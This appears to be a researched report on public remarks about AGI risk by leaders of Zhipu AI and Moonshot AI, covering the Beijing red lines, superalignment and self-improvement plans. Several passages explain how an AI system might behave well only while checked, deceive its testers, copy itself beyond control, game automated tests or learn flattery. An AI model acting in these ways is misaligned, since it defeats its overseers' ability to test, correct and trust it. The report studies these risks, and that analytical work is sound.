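# What the founders of Chinese AGI startups said about AGI risk

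## The companies, their leaders and the kinds of remark

Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Baichuan are young Chinese companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Between 2023 and 2025, their leaders said openly that they wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Some researchers think that AI this capable, or somewhat more so, could escape human control or even cause human extinction. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which also aim to build AGI, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This report examines whether the Chinese founders also said that AGI might be dangerous.

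Expecting AGI within a few years could make a founder more or less likely to talk about its risks. Such a founder has more reason to think about how AGI might go wrong than someone who treats AI as a feature to add to a search engine. But the founder also has investors to reassure, and may prefer to avoid the subject. China's large, established technology companies (Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei) offer a comparison, because they built similar models but also had older businesses to protect.

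### The five startups

Journalists often group the five with a sixth company, 01.AI, under the nickname "AI tigers", as KrASIA's *After tech giants, a new cohort of “AI tigers” finds footing* does. Zhipu, the oldest, dates from 2019, according to the technology news site TechNode, which covered a 2025 talk by the company's chief operating officer, Zhang Fan. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) gives 2022 for MiniMax, and Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026) gives 2023 for the other three. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, using the word AGI helped to attract money, so a founder who used it in 2023 may have believed in AGI for years or may have been responding to the market.

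| Company | Founded | Leader, 2023–2025 | Earlier career | Stated aim regarding AGI | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | 2019 | Zhang Peng, chief executive; Tang Jie, founder and chief scientist | Computer science at Tsinghua University, where Tang is a professor | AGI, along a five-level scale from OpenAI | Listed in Hong Kong |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Yang Zhilin, founder and chief executive | Research at Google Brain and Meta AI | AGI and a successful product, each as a goal in itself | Private; preparing to list |
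| MiniMax | 2022 | Yan Junjie, founder and chief executive | Vice-president at SenseTime, a computer-vision company | AGI for ordinary users, under the slogan "Intelligence with everyone" | Listed in Hong Kong |
| StepFun | 2023 | Jiang Daxin, founder and chief executive | Vice-president at Microsoft | AGI by way of models that handle images and sound as well as text | Private; listing plan on hold |
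| Baichuan | 2023 | Wang Xiaochuan, founder and chief executive | Head of the search engine Sogou | AGI, later approached through medicine | Private; changed course |

Baichuan's last table cell is based on 节点财经's *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026), a business column that describes Baichuan and 01.AI as dropping out of the competition in general-purpose models one after the other. Zhipu and MiniMax began trading in January 2026. Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, reported that Moonshot hoped to list early in 2027. StepFun had paused its plan to list by early December, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *陈吉宁落马后 阶跃星辰和无问芯穹据报暂停赴港上市* (2026).

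StepFun's leadership has also changed. The technology outlet 智东西, in *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026), reported that Yin Qi, a co-founder of the face-recognition company Megvii, became chairman in January 2026 and took charge of overall strategy and technical direction. Jiang remained chief executive. His remarks up to the end of 2025 predate this change, so they are a poor guide to what StepFun's leadership thinks now.

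### AGI, superintelligence and loss of control

AGI has no agreed test, and the startups did not all mean the same thing by the term. According to TechNode, Zhang Fan tied Zhipu's plans to OpenAI's five levels, which run from basic dialogue to collective intelligence. On this view, a company at one of the lower levels can truthfully say it is on the way to AGI.

Yang Zhilin described AGI differently in a February 2024 interview with the Chinese publication Overseas Unicorn, which ChinaTalk published in English as *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. He divided AGI technology into three layers. The bottom layer consists of next-token prediction, which means training a model to guess the next piece of a text, and the scaling law, the finding that models improve predictably as developers increase computing power, data and model size. The middle layer holds two unsolved problems: how to represent everything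 from a book to a three-dimensional world in one general form, and what to do when training data runs short. The top layer contains the abilities users notice, such as reading very long documents or planning in several steps. These layers are more a research agenda than a definition of AGI. Readers can learn little from a founder's estimate of when AGI will arrive unless they know what the founder means by the term.

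Superintelligence (also ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is AI that outperforms people in all or nearly all intellectual tasks. Some speakers treat it as a later stage than AGI, while others switch between the two terms within a sentence.

Loss of control, in Chinese *shikong* (失控), is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The usual argument for fearing it is that developers train a model on examples and scores rather than writing out its goals, so it may end up pursuing something they didn't intend. While the system is weak, people notice the difference and fix it. But a system more capable than its supervisors might behave well while they are checking, because correction would interfere with its goals. By the time the difference shows, the system may have copied itself to other computers, or gained enough money and influence that nobody can switch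 it off.

Sceptics dispute nearly every step of this argument. Some doubt that trained models have stable goals. Others expect engineers to find the faults along the way, as they did with aircraft, and point out that very capable systems run in data centres that people own and can unplug. Proponents reply that an AI system, unlike an aircraft, may try to pass its inspections, and that owning the hardware helps only if someone knows there is a reason to unplug it.

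### Two uses of "alignment"

Alignment, *duiqi* (对齐) in Chinese, means making an AI system pursue what people intend. Developers use the word for two rather different jobs.

In its everyday sense, alignment is a stage in making a chatbot. A model trained only on a huge body of text can continue any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions. So developers show it examples of good answers, or ask people to compare pairs of answers, and then adjust the model towards the ones people preferred. Afterwards it follows instructions, keeps a certain tone and refuses some requests. Yang used the word in this sense when he told Overseas Unicorn that data for "alignment" costs more to obtain than data for "pre-training", the other type he named. He said a company that learned to generate alignment data itself might cut the cost by several orders of magnitude.

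The second job is keeping control of a system that could escape correction. The usual method, training on people's preferences, depends on a person who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once a system produces work that its supervisors cannot check, their preferences are a poor guide to whether the work is sound, and training on them may teach the system to produce work that only looks sound. Researchers call this harder problem superalignment, meaning the alignment of systems more capable than the people who supervise them.

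One of Yang's answers falls between the two, because it says something substantial about alignment without discussing catastrophe. The interviewers had brought up interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which the American company Anthropic was promoting. Yang replied that interpretability is fundamentally about trust, and that a model which almost never made things up would not need it. He added that alignment also follows a scaling law, so the right data can solve it. This view is defensible for a chatbot but inadequate for a system that could escape correction, because accurate answers do not show what a system will do when it acts on its own, and nobody has examples of superhuman systems behaving well. Yang did not say which kind of system he meant.

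### Sorting the remarks

It is therefore more useful to sort the founders' remarks by what they assert, and three kinds are enough. Counting how often each founder said "safety" or "alignment" would be misleading.

An AGI forecast is a remark that AGI or superintelligence is coming, or about when or how it will come. An invented example is "We will have AGI within ten years, and video will be the key to it."

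General safety language covers trust, responsibility, privacy, false answers, harmful content, regulation, and alignment in its everyday sense. An example is "Our models must be safe, reliable and in line with human values."

A catastrophe remark is a statement that advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or loss of control. An example is "A system smarter than we are might one day stop us from switching it off."

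Denials also count as catastrophe remarks, because the question is whether founders were willing to discuss catastrophe in public. A founder who calls human extinction by AI a film plot has still discussed it. How worried the founder was is a separate question, and much harder to judge from a transcript.

Some remarks are hard to classify. If a founder says that people must learn to align superintelligence but doesn't say what happens if they fail, the remark counts as general safety language, even though it goes beyond talk of polite chatbots. A remark that combines several kinds counts as the most serious of them.

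Forecasts are harder to classify, because a listener may find one alarming when the speaker did not. Yang compared present-day AI to a black box with two inputs, a power cable and a data cable, and said that the next generation would have to "unplug the data cable", so that electricity alone would keep producing intelligence. Yang thought that by 2026 models might use far more computation in running than in training, much of it to produce their own training data. People who study loss of control worry about something close to this, AI that improves itself with little human input, but Yang proposed it as a way around a shortage of text. This report counts it as an AGI forecast because it classifies remarks by what the speaker said, not by what others might infer.

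Each remark is also labelled as prompted if it answers an interviewer's question about risk, or unprompted if the speaker raised the subject. Unprompted remarks are better evidence of what is on someone's mind, although prompted answers can also be revealing, especially when the speaker dodges the question. The distinction is less clear at conferences. A founder who agrees to speak at a forum on AI safety knows the subject in advance, so the invitation partly prompts the remark, but it still counts as unprompted if nobody asks a question.

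The second label is the audience, Chinese or foreign, based on where and in what language the remark was first published. Yang's interview counts as Chinese because Overseas Unicorn published it for Chinese readers before the English version appeared. The audience matters because a founder who mentioned extinction only to foreigners may have been telling them what they wanted to hear. Founders speaking to Chinese audiences had other cues about what to say, including official Chinese statements that named risks from AI.

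### What the evidence can bear

Most of what these founders said survives as edited text. The Overseas Unicorn interview credits three interviewers and an editor, and readers can't tell what the editor took out. If an editor cuts a question but keeps the answer, a prompted remark can look unprompted and could be mislabelled. News reports preserve even less of the original wording. TechNode quotes a few sentences of Zhang Fan's talk directly and paraphrases the rest, including the link between Zhipu's plans and OpenAI's levels.

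Translation adds further problems. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a founder who promises *anquan* may mean protection from hackers. *Shikong* (失控, "loss of control") is an ordinary word that also describes a skidding car. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, begins with a word that means "general-purpose", so it can be translated as "general-purpose AI", which sounds much tamer. ChinaTalk prints the Chinese beside its English in one such case, which lets readers check the translation. Translators also choose what they think foreigners will want to read, so they are more likely to translate a remark on extinction than one on the price of computing.

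Inconsistent names make searching harder. ChinaTalk's introduction spells the name of Moonshot's founder "Yang Zhiling" at one point and "Yang Zhilin" elsewhere. Fortune (2026) calls the same company Knowledge Atlas, Z.ai and Zhipu AI within a few lines.

Pages also disappear, because Chinese companies and technology writers publish a great deal on WeChat, a messaging and publishing app where an account's owner or the platform can remove a post at any time. ChinaTalk links to both the original of Yang's interview and an archived copy, but many interviews have no archived copy. When a post is gone, there is usually no way to learn who removed it or why.

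Some remarks were never made public. In January 2026, Yan Junjie spoke at a symposium that China's premier, Li Qiang, held to collect opinions on the government's annual work report and the next five-year plan. Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier* translates the official account, which names the speakers but merges their remarks into one short summary about the economy. The account does not show whether Yan talked about AI risk.

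Finding no remark about catastrophe does not prove that a founder kept silent, and how strongly it suggests silence depends on how often the founder gave interviews. If a founder brings up catastrophe in one interview out of ten, at random, three surviving interviews will contain no such remark about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and thirty will contain none about 4 per cent of the time. The lack of any such remark is therefore fairly good evidence of reluctance or lack of interest if the founder gave many long interviews, but hardly evidence at all if the founder rarely spoke to the press.

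## Zhipu AI: Zhang Peng and Tang Jie on alignment and superintelligence

Two people speak for Zhipu in public. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, speaks mostly to customers, investors and reporters. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist, speaks mostly to other researchers and has regularly discussed superintelligence in his talks since at least 2024.

### Tang's slides, 2023 and 2024

In the second half of 2023, Tang laid out a ten-year plan in the slides *大模型时代的认知智能* ("Cognitive intelligence in the era of large models"). The goal for year one was to "align with OpenAI" (对齐OpenAI). Tang was using *duiqi* in a third sense, catching up: a Chinese model should do what ChatGPT did, with technology that China fully owned. By year three, models should produce content that was trustworthy, reliable, safe and explainable, so the plan treated safety as a quality of the text a model produces. The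 plan put AGI in year ten, and for Tang it included expressing emotions, discovering scientific laws and having a rudimentary form of consciousness. Tang also listed "the consciousness and values of large models" as a research topic, under self-reflective learning.

By May 2024 Tang was using the word "superalignment". OpenAI had made it popular the previous July, when it set up a superalignment team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. In the abstract of *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, his keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Tang (2024) promised to discuss the "opportunities, challenges, and risks of AGI". His 66 slides contain little about risks, though he may have said more about them in the talk itself. On a slide about plans for GLM-4.5 and later models, he wrote "SuperIntelligence and SuperAlignment" and listed superalignment and AI security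 beside two engineering projects.

Tang was more explicit in Chinese later that year. In *GLM* (2024), he named three research directions, one of which was to "research superalignment, solve the safety problem of superintelligence" (研究超级对齐，解决超级智能的安全问题). He also asked how to achieve superalignment that accords with human values. So Tang thought superintelligence had a safety problem, but he didn't specify what it was, which makes the line a borderline case of general safety language.

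In the same slides, Tang said he expected AI to learn by itself, surpass people across the board and become superintelligent "soon". He defined "soon" as 5 to 20 years from 2023, or between 2028 and 2043.

Tang promised "research" on superalignment but gave no method, budget, team or deadline. He gave more detail on one of the other two directions, an operating system built around a language model, with diagrams of its memory, tools and applications. His colleague Minlie Huang came closer to a technical programme. Huang was deputy director of Tsinghua's Foundation Model Center, which Tang names on the cover of his Chinese slides. Huang (2024), in *The super alignment of super intelligence with large language models*, a talk in Hong Kong, covered alignment algorithms and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model and researchers check whether the model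 ends up better than its supervisor. This bears directly on how people could supervise a system whose work they can't check. But Huang defined super intelligence as "human-level or even beyond" and thought the world had already witnessed it, with models such as GPT-4, Claude and GLM-4. Under that definition, superalignment may involve little more than making today's chatbots behave well.

Tang's route to superintelligence is relevant to what Zhang signed in Beijing. In the ICLR slides, Tang described a future system, GLM-zero, that would learn by instructing, reflecting on and criticising itself, and called it "our plan since 2019". In the Chinese slides, he described a similar step from GPT to "GPT-zero", which would take AI past human ability.

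### The red lines Zhang signed in Beijing

Zhang had by then signed a much blunter text, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It came out of the second meeting of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS), held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Chinese and Western scientists have met at IDAIS since October 2023 to agree on joint statements. The signatories warned that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They named misuse and loss of control as the sources of the danger, and compared the cooperation they wanted with the efforts that helped avert nuclear war. They proposed five red lines, things that no AI system should do or be able to do, whoever builds it.

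The first red line says that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems that are at least as capable, without explicit human approval and assistance. A system that can improve itself may soon differ from the version its developers tested. The wording doesn't forbid GLM-zero outright, because a developer could approve each round of self-training. How much it allows depends on what counts as assistance. If an engineer starts the process and the model does everything else for three months, people could reasonably disagree about whether that crosses the line.

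The second is that no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". The signatories did not define "unduly", which would be hard to do. For example, nobody proposes to ban a trading program for whatever influence it gains by making its owner rich.

The third is that no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention. This danger can arise even when people fully control the AI, because it comes from what they want the AI to do.

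Under the fourth, no system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A system that helps a human hacker would not cross this line, however much damage the hacker did.

Under the fifth, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four. The others depend on this one because developers test whether a model can design a weapon or copy itself, and those tests are worthless if the model can hide its abilities.

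The signatories also proposed ways to enforce the lines. They asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and said developers should bear the burden of proving that their systems would not cross the lines. They called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, called the signatures of Zhang and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, notable in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, because neither had previously expressed major concerns about the risks of the most advanced AI. It added that the statement had no binding requirements. Neither company had therefore committed to any concrete safety measure, including the one-third spending figure that Zhang endorsed.

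The signature still counts as a strong catastrophe remark, because the signed text covers loss of control and existential risk. It also counts as unprompted under the rule for conferences, although someone else chose the subject.

### Seoul and Venice

Ten weeks later, Zhang made a statement for the AI Seoul Summit, where Zhipu signed the Seoul Commitments. He tied the pursuit of AGI to aligning AI systems with human values. Taken alone, the remark is general safety language. Zhang did not mention what might happen if a company built AGI and failed to align it, though the Beijing signatories had spelled this out. His wording could also describe either a chatbot that declines to insult people or a superintelligence that lets people switch it off.

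Tang signed the statement from the third dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024. Its participants called AI safety a "global public good", something every country benefits from and should help to provide. According to the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page, they asked for international agreements and institutions to prepare for emergencies, fuller safety guarantees from developers, and research into ways of checking the safety claims of companies and governments. They also warned that loss of human control over advanced AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity. No leader of Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun or Baichuan signed either the Beijing or the Venice statement.

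### "Falling far short in many areas"

Zhang made his best-known remark about superintelligence on 30 September 2025, when Zhipu released its model GLM-4.6. The week before, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had predicted that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Reuters reported that Zhang considered the concept too vague to attach to a timeline. He thought matching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 might mean surpassing people in "one or several aspects, but likely still falling far short in many areas".

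News reports made Zhang's forecast sound either hopeful or sceptical. The Reuters story opens with the claim that superintelligence "may be available by 2030", while Free Malaysia Today put the doubt in its headline, *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* (2025). Under the usual definition of superintelligence, Zhang was predicting that it would not exist by 2030. This is compatible with Tang's forecast, whose range runs to 2043.

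Zhang's prediction for 2030 was a forecast about the timing of AGI, and it doesn't show whether he still worried about the dangers he had warned of eighteen months earlier. Three of the Beijing red lines concern particular skills: designing weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving testers. An AI could cross any of them while falling far short of people in many other areas. Such a lopsided AI may be easier to control than one that is better than people at everything, since a system that hacks brilliantly but cannot plan a week ahead would struggle to evade human control for long. But Zhang did not make that argument, and his forecast doesn't imply it.

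### Both men in 2026

Zhipu and Tsinghua University held the AGI-Next conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026, two days after Zhipu's shares began trading. Tang brought together Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent, although Zhipu competes with all three companies. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translated about half of the transcript.

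Tang's keynote was about making machines think like people. He said computers have three basic abilities: representing data and computing on it, programming, and search. Each can already exceed the human equivalent, in storage capacity, in the complexity of the logic or in speed. He argued that combining the three might produce "so-called 'superintelligence'", perhaps exceeding people "in certain areas". That is a much lower bar than in his 2024 slides, where superintelligence surpassed people in every area. It is close to Zhang's position of the previous September, except that Zhang would not have called it superintelligence without a caveat.

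He also thought that machines might become self-aware and that this was worth exploring. By self-awareness he partly meant that a model could explain why it produced something and what its goals were. A safety researcher would want such a model, since the fear behind loss of control is that a system may have goals nobody knows about. Tang presented this ability as the next thing to teach a machine, on the way to perhaps giving it consciousness. He did not discuss danger in the translated keynote, though he was not avoiding all unwelcome subjects, since he said that China's gap with American models might be widening.

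Zhang could easily have raised the risk of catastrophe in the first half of 2026, when Fang Sanwen, the founder of the investment platform Xueqiu, interviewed him at length. The interview appears in English as Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. Fang asked about the relationship between humans and AI and mentioned the fear of losing one's job. Zhang acknowledged "a real challenge", because people had never had to coexist with something that could talk to them almost as an equal. But he said people had also feared being replaced in earlier upheavals and had come through. He concluded that AI "may not be an absolute crisis" and might even speed up human evolution.

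This remark is better classed as prompted, general safety language than as a remark about catastrophe. It comes close to denying catastrophe, but the question was about jobs, and "replaced" most naturally means replaced at work. The argument from history also works much better for jobs than for loss of control, because workers adapted to the power loom over decades and did not face a machine that could outwit them.

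Two other passages in the interview are relevant to control, although Zhang did not mention it in either. He explained that developers had turned to neural networks partly because they gave up on understanding every internal mechanism. They treat the model as a black box and judge it by its results, he said, and nobody could fully understand even a model that came arbitrarily close to a human. This is central to concerns about loss of control, but Zhang presented it as technical history. He also described Zhipu's five-level path to AGI, which runs from knowledge through reasoning, self-learning and rudimentary consciousness to full consciousness. It differs from the OpenAI scale that his colleague Zhang Fan had used. Zhang placed current models somewhere in the middle of the third level and did not comment on whether a company should build the last two.

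Tang, meanwhile, was becoming more specific about what he wanted to build. In May 2026 he posted a long piece on X about long-horizon tasks, meaning jobs that take an AI hours or weeks of independent work. According to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), he used hacking as his example. An AI may be no more talented than the best human hackers, but it can work around the clock and run as thousands of copies, so it may eventually replace some of them. Autonomous hacking on that scale comes close to two of the Beijing red lines, but Tang was interested in what such a system could accomplish.

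Safety came up again in a letter to staff on 11 July. According to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026), Tang announced a plan to put AGI research ahead of short-term sales, with four priorities: long-horizon tasks, autonomous agent systems, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance". He singled out mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's decisions to its internal workings, as a major direction for safety research. This goes further than the 2024 slides because it names a method, and it addresses the black box that Zhang had only described.

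Tang's internal letter, which 周鑫雨 published in *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信* (2026), is addressed both to Zhipu's staff and to "partners who care about the future of AI". Zhipu had sold new shares worth about HK$31.4 billion two days earlier and, as 字母榜 points out, had committed to spending the money by the end of 2027, so investors were bound to read the letter as an account of where their money would go. This gave Tang a reason to sound responsible, but it also lends the letter some weight, because he was telling people who had just bought shares that safety would be one of four things the company spent on. A spending figure would be far better evidence of how much safety would get than the word "extreme".

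At about the same time, Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, reported Tang's view that AI security comes from openness and not from barriers. The Chinese government was then considering restrictions on foreign access to the country's best open models. Supporters of Tang's view usually argue that more people can inspect an open model and find its faults. Critics usually reply that a company cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it, and that users can strip out its safeguards. Their reply is strongest for weapons and cyberattacks, where a single malicious user is enough to cause serious harm. Zhipu also had a commercial interest in the debate, since it gives away some of its leading models.

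In November 2026, Tang made the remark in his own name that comes closest to addressing loss of control. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported that he saw recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own development, as a critical path to AGI, and that he argued it could transform research while creating new risks for human oversight. This is a borderline case, because the words are a reporter's paraphrase and weaker oversight is not the same as loss of control. But the remark does connect self-improvement with people's ability to supervise AI, which Tang had not done in years of talking about the subject.

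He was also describing his own company's plan. A system that trains itself without human assistance would cross the first of the Beijing red lines. However, Zhang, not Tang, signed that statement, and "fully self-training" may mean that the model produces its own training data while engineers approve every step. Zhipu could settle the question by publishing which steps require approval and who gives it.

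In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) had the impression that Chinese AI companies had come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, and suspected that this shaped how they thought about risk. This description fits Zhang quite well but fits Tang poorly, because he has been forecasting superintelligence since 2023. Something else must explain why Tang says little about catastrophe.

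### Whose words were they?

The two strongest statements, those of Beijing and Venice, were collective texts, and Zhang and Tang may not have written any part of either. One could object that they signed to be polite, or to look respectable to foreigners, and that their signatures are not evidence of what they thought.

The Beijing statement was at least as much Chinese as foreign. Thirteen of the 24 signatories came from Chinese universities, research institutes, companies or government. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence co-hosted the meeting, and the statement has a Chinese version with its own title, 北京AI安全国际共识. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, describes the officials as enthusiastic. A Chinese chief executive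 who signed the statement could therefore expect his government to know about it.

Zhang Peng's signature is good evidence that he was willing to be associated with the warning, but weak evidence that it was on his mind. Within about two weeks of signing, according to AI Safety in China, two other signatories had made the case in their own words to Chinese audiences. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua, told the magazine China Newsweek that countries shared an obvious interest in preventing loss of control. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy, argued at a round table that at least 10 or 15 per cent of AI research spending should go to safety because AI might lead to human extinction. So it was possible to say such things publicly in Chinese in March 2024, though it was no doubt easier for these two because neither was running a company that sold language models. Zhang Peng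 has given long interviews since then, and in the one with Fang he passed over several chances to repeat what he had signed.

The objection is weaker against Tang. He had put superalignment on his own slides before he signed in Venice, and he made his plainest statement about the safety of superintelligence in Chinese. His English keynote to an international audience that same year was vaguer.

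## Moonshot AI: Yang Zhilin's answers when asked about safety

Yang Zhilin signed neither the Beijing nor the Venice statement, so the evidence of his views on AGI risk comes from his interviews and talks. Two of the longest interviews appeared eight days apart in February 2024. Overseas Unicorn asked mostly about technology. In *Moonshot's Yang Zhilin looks back to a year of LLM startup* (2024), Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News also asked him about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and protecting humanity.

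Moonshot then had 80 employees and had not yet matched GPT-4, OpenAI's best model. It was also raising money, and Zhang Xiaojun reported a round of more than $1 billion led by Alibaba. Moonshot declined to comment on the round. Yang's opinions carry more weight now. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Yang Zhilin* (2026), the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of AI and chip stocks.

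### Four exchanges with Tencent News

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google in 2023 and was warning that AI might escape human control. When asked about Hinton's repeated calls for AI safety, Yang replied that this concern "indicates that he has great confidence" in how far the technology will grow. Yang had just rejected the doubts about language models raised by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and he called Hinton LeCun's opposite.

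Yang's description of Hinton is accurate but leaves out half of Hinton's position. Hinton's worry that AI will outwit people assumes that it will become very capable. Yang shared that expectation, putting the chance that the scaling law would ultimately fail at "about 0". But Hinton also concluded that people might be unable to control such a system, which Yang neither accepted nor disputed. Under the scheme used for all the founders, Yang's answer counts as a prompted AGI forecast.

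Yang predicted that the most successful AGI company would be bigger than any company today. Zhang Xiaojun asked what he would do to protect humanity if he became chief executive of this "AI empire". Yang thought the question was premature: "Thinking about this now is lacking some preconditions." But he added that Moonshot was willing to cooperate with others in society and to put more safety measures in its models.

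The first half of that reply is understandable, because the company had only 80 employees. However, Yang had said earlier in the same interview that "some degree of AGI" would exist within three years. That is not long to work out how to supervise a system whose work people cannot check, and nobody had a solution in 2024. Yang also offered more safety measures but did not say which ones, so he could have meant filters for rude answers.

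Near the end of the interview, Zhang Xiaojun asked Yang what he would least like to see if AGI continued to develop. Yang said he was "rather optimistic about this" and believed AGI could help human civilisation reach its next stage. He named no bad outcome, though he could have chosen one far less severe than extinction, such as unemployment or fraud.

In the fourth exchange, Yang was asked whether he had felt anxious during the past year. He described life at a startup, comparing his work to building a rocket, with daily discussions about which fuel would make it go faster and "how to prevent it from exploding". He later returned to the image, saying that Moonshot had built a prototype, was making test flights and had worked out some of the fuel recipe. He connected this with early signs that customers wanted the product. Because the rocket stands for the company, the remark about an explosion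 should not be counted as a statement about AI risk, even though it sounds like a warning.

Interviewers from Overseas Unicorn also called the pursuit of AGI a gamble of several hundred billion dollars and asked Yang whether he had considered its ultimate impact on society. He predicted that software embodying the intelligence of 1,000 programmers would give way to software embodying that of a million people. He said fewer people might work for money, and more might spend their time in a "spiritual world", perhaps a vast virtual one. He described only long-term changes that he seemed to welcome or at least not to mind.

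### Alignment as a problem of data

Yang was discussing false answers when he said that alignment follows a scaling law, and the two English translations differ on how much he claimed. In ChinaTalk's version, alignment itself "can be solved as long as the right data can be found". In the version on the website GreaterWrong, he first says that scaling can solve hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, then mentions that alignment has a scaling law too and adds that "it" can definitely be solved with the right data. "It" most naturally means hallucination in that version. On that reading, he made the fairly ordinary engineering claim that developers can train a model to stop inventing facts if they have enough good examples.

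The broader claim needs more support. A scaling law for alignment would mean that some measure of bad behaviour falls predictably as developers add examples. False answers are easy to measure because people can compare them with the facts. Loss of control has no comparable measure. Developers can test whether a model accepts correction, and the score may improve steadily as they add training data. But the score would improve in the same way if the model had learned to recognise tests, so developers could not tell from it whether the model would also accept correction outside tests.

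Yang also said that data about human preferences is very limited and that developers cannot do without it. If models generate alignment data, as he proposed, the examples used to train a model on human preferences will come largely from a second model. Any errors in how that second model represents those preferences can be repeated across millions of examples, and generating more examples will not correct them.

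### Self-improvement as a goal

Yang's proposal to "unplug the data cable" was part of a plan with a timeline. He told Tencent News that the next two milestones, both of which Moonshot would pursue, were a single model able to represent every kind of data and AI that could "continuously improve without human data input". He expected both within two to three years, which means by early 2026 to early 2027, and possibly sooner.

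The simplest form of self-improvement works like this:

1. Developers give a model problems in mathematics or programming, together with a program that can check the answers.
2. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and the program throws out the failures.
3. Developers train the model on the successful attempts.
4. The improved model solves problems that its predecessor could not, which provides harder examples for the next round.

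Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in fifty attempts. This method trains the model on that one success, where otherwise a mathematician might have to write out a solution. After training, the model might succeed once in five attempts. Yang told Overseas Unicorn that data was relatively easy to generate for limited problems such as mathematics and code, but that no complete solution existed for general problems.

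In a more ambitious form, AI would also do the developers' work of designing experiments, writing the training code and deciding what to try next. Yang may have had some of this in mind when he explained why an AGI company would not need many people. He predicted that models at "the GPT-6 level and beyond can completely self-improve". Only then, he said, could "we break through the bounds of capacity that humans currently possess". His reasoning is that a model that learns from human writing may struggle to surpass the people who wrote it, so human data eventually limits what the model can do.

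Safety researchers can agree with all of this and still worry about the same step. Human data limits a model, but it also gives people a chance to see what the model is learning. Once the model produces its own training material, much depends on the automatic checks, which have gaps. A program that tests code covers only the cases somebody thought of, so a model may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. Those false successes would then go into the next round of training, and developers would see the score rise.

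The gaps become harder to find as the model improves, because the people looking for them understand less of its work. In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, asks what happens if self-evolving AI should "evolve to use human limitations to achieve its goal". No one would have to design this behaviour. If a human reviewer scores some of the answers and flattery raises the scores, training will make the model better at flattery.

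The fear extends beyond researchers. jacquesthibs reported that the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November 2026 that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. *Qiushi* said this might threaten human survival but did not call for a slowdown.

AlphaGo Zero gives decent support to Yang's side, but it only played Go, and Yang wanted general systems. Google's DeepMind built the program in 2017. It became the best Go player in the world by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from, and nothing bad happened. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so the program could not score well while doing something its makers did not want. Nobody has written such exact rules for running a company or giving medical advice.

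His defenders could also say that an AI system could improve without human data and still need human approval for each round, as the Beijing red line on self-improvement would require. Yang did not rule this out, but he did not discuss who would decide when to continue.

### From the November 2024 press meeting to 2026

Moonshot took a step towards this goal in November 2024 with k0-math, a model that reasons at length before answering. Yang presented it to reporters, including APPSO, in *Conversation with Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin*. He hoped the model would develop its own ways of thinking and did not want to give it fixed templates for reasoning. The results were sometimes funny. When asked to add one and one, the model treated the question as a possible trick, tried the sum with apples and then with hours, and concluded that the answer was two.

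AI development still relied on human data, but Yang expected it to need much less. He said people could not label every chain of reasoning, so developers would use AI to multiply the effect of human work. A hundred labelled examples could achieve a lot, "because the rest is AI thinking by itself".

When asked at the same meeting about competition with ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, he said it would be a great outcome "no matter who achieves AGI". He probably meant to sound gracious about a rival. But taken literally, the remark is hard to reconcile with serious worry about loss of control, because someone who worried about that would care a great deal about who builds AGI and how carefully.

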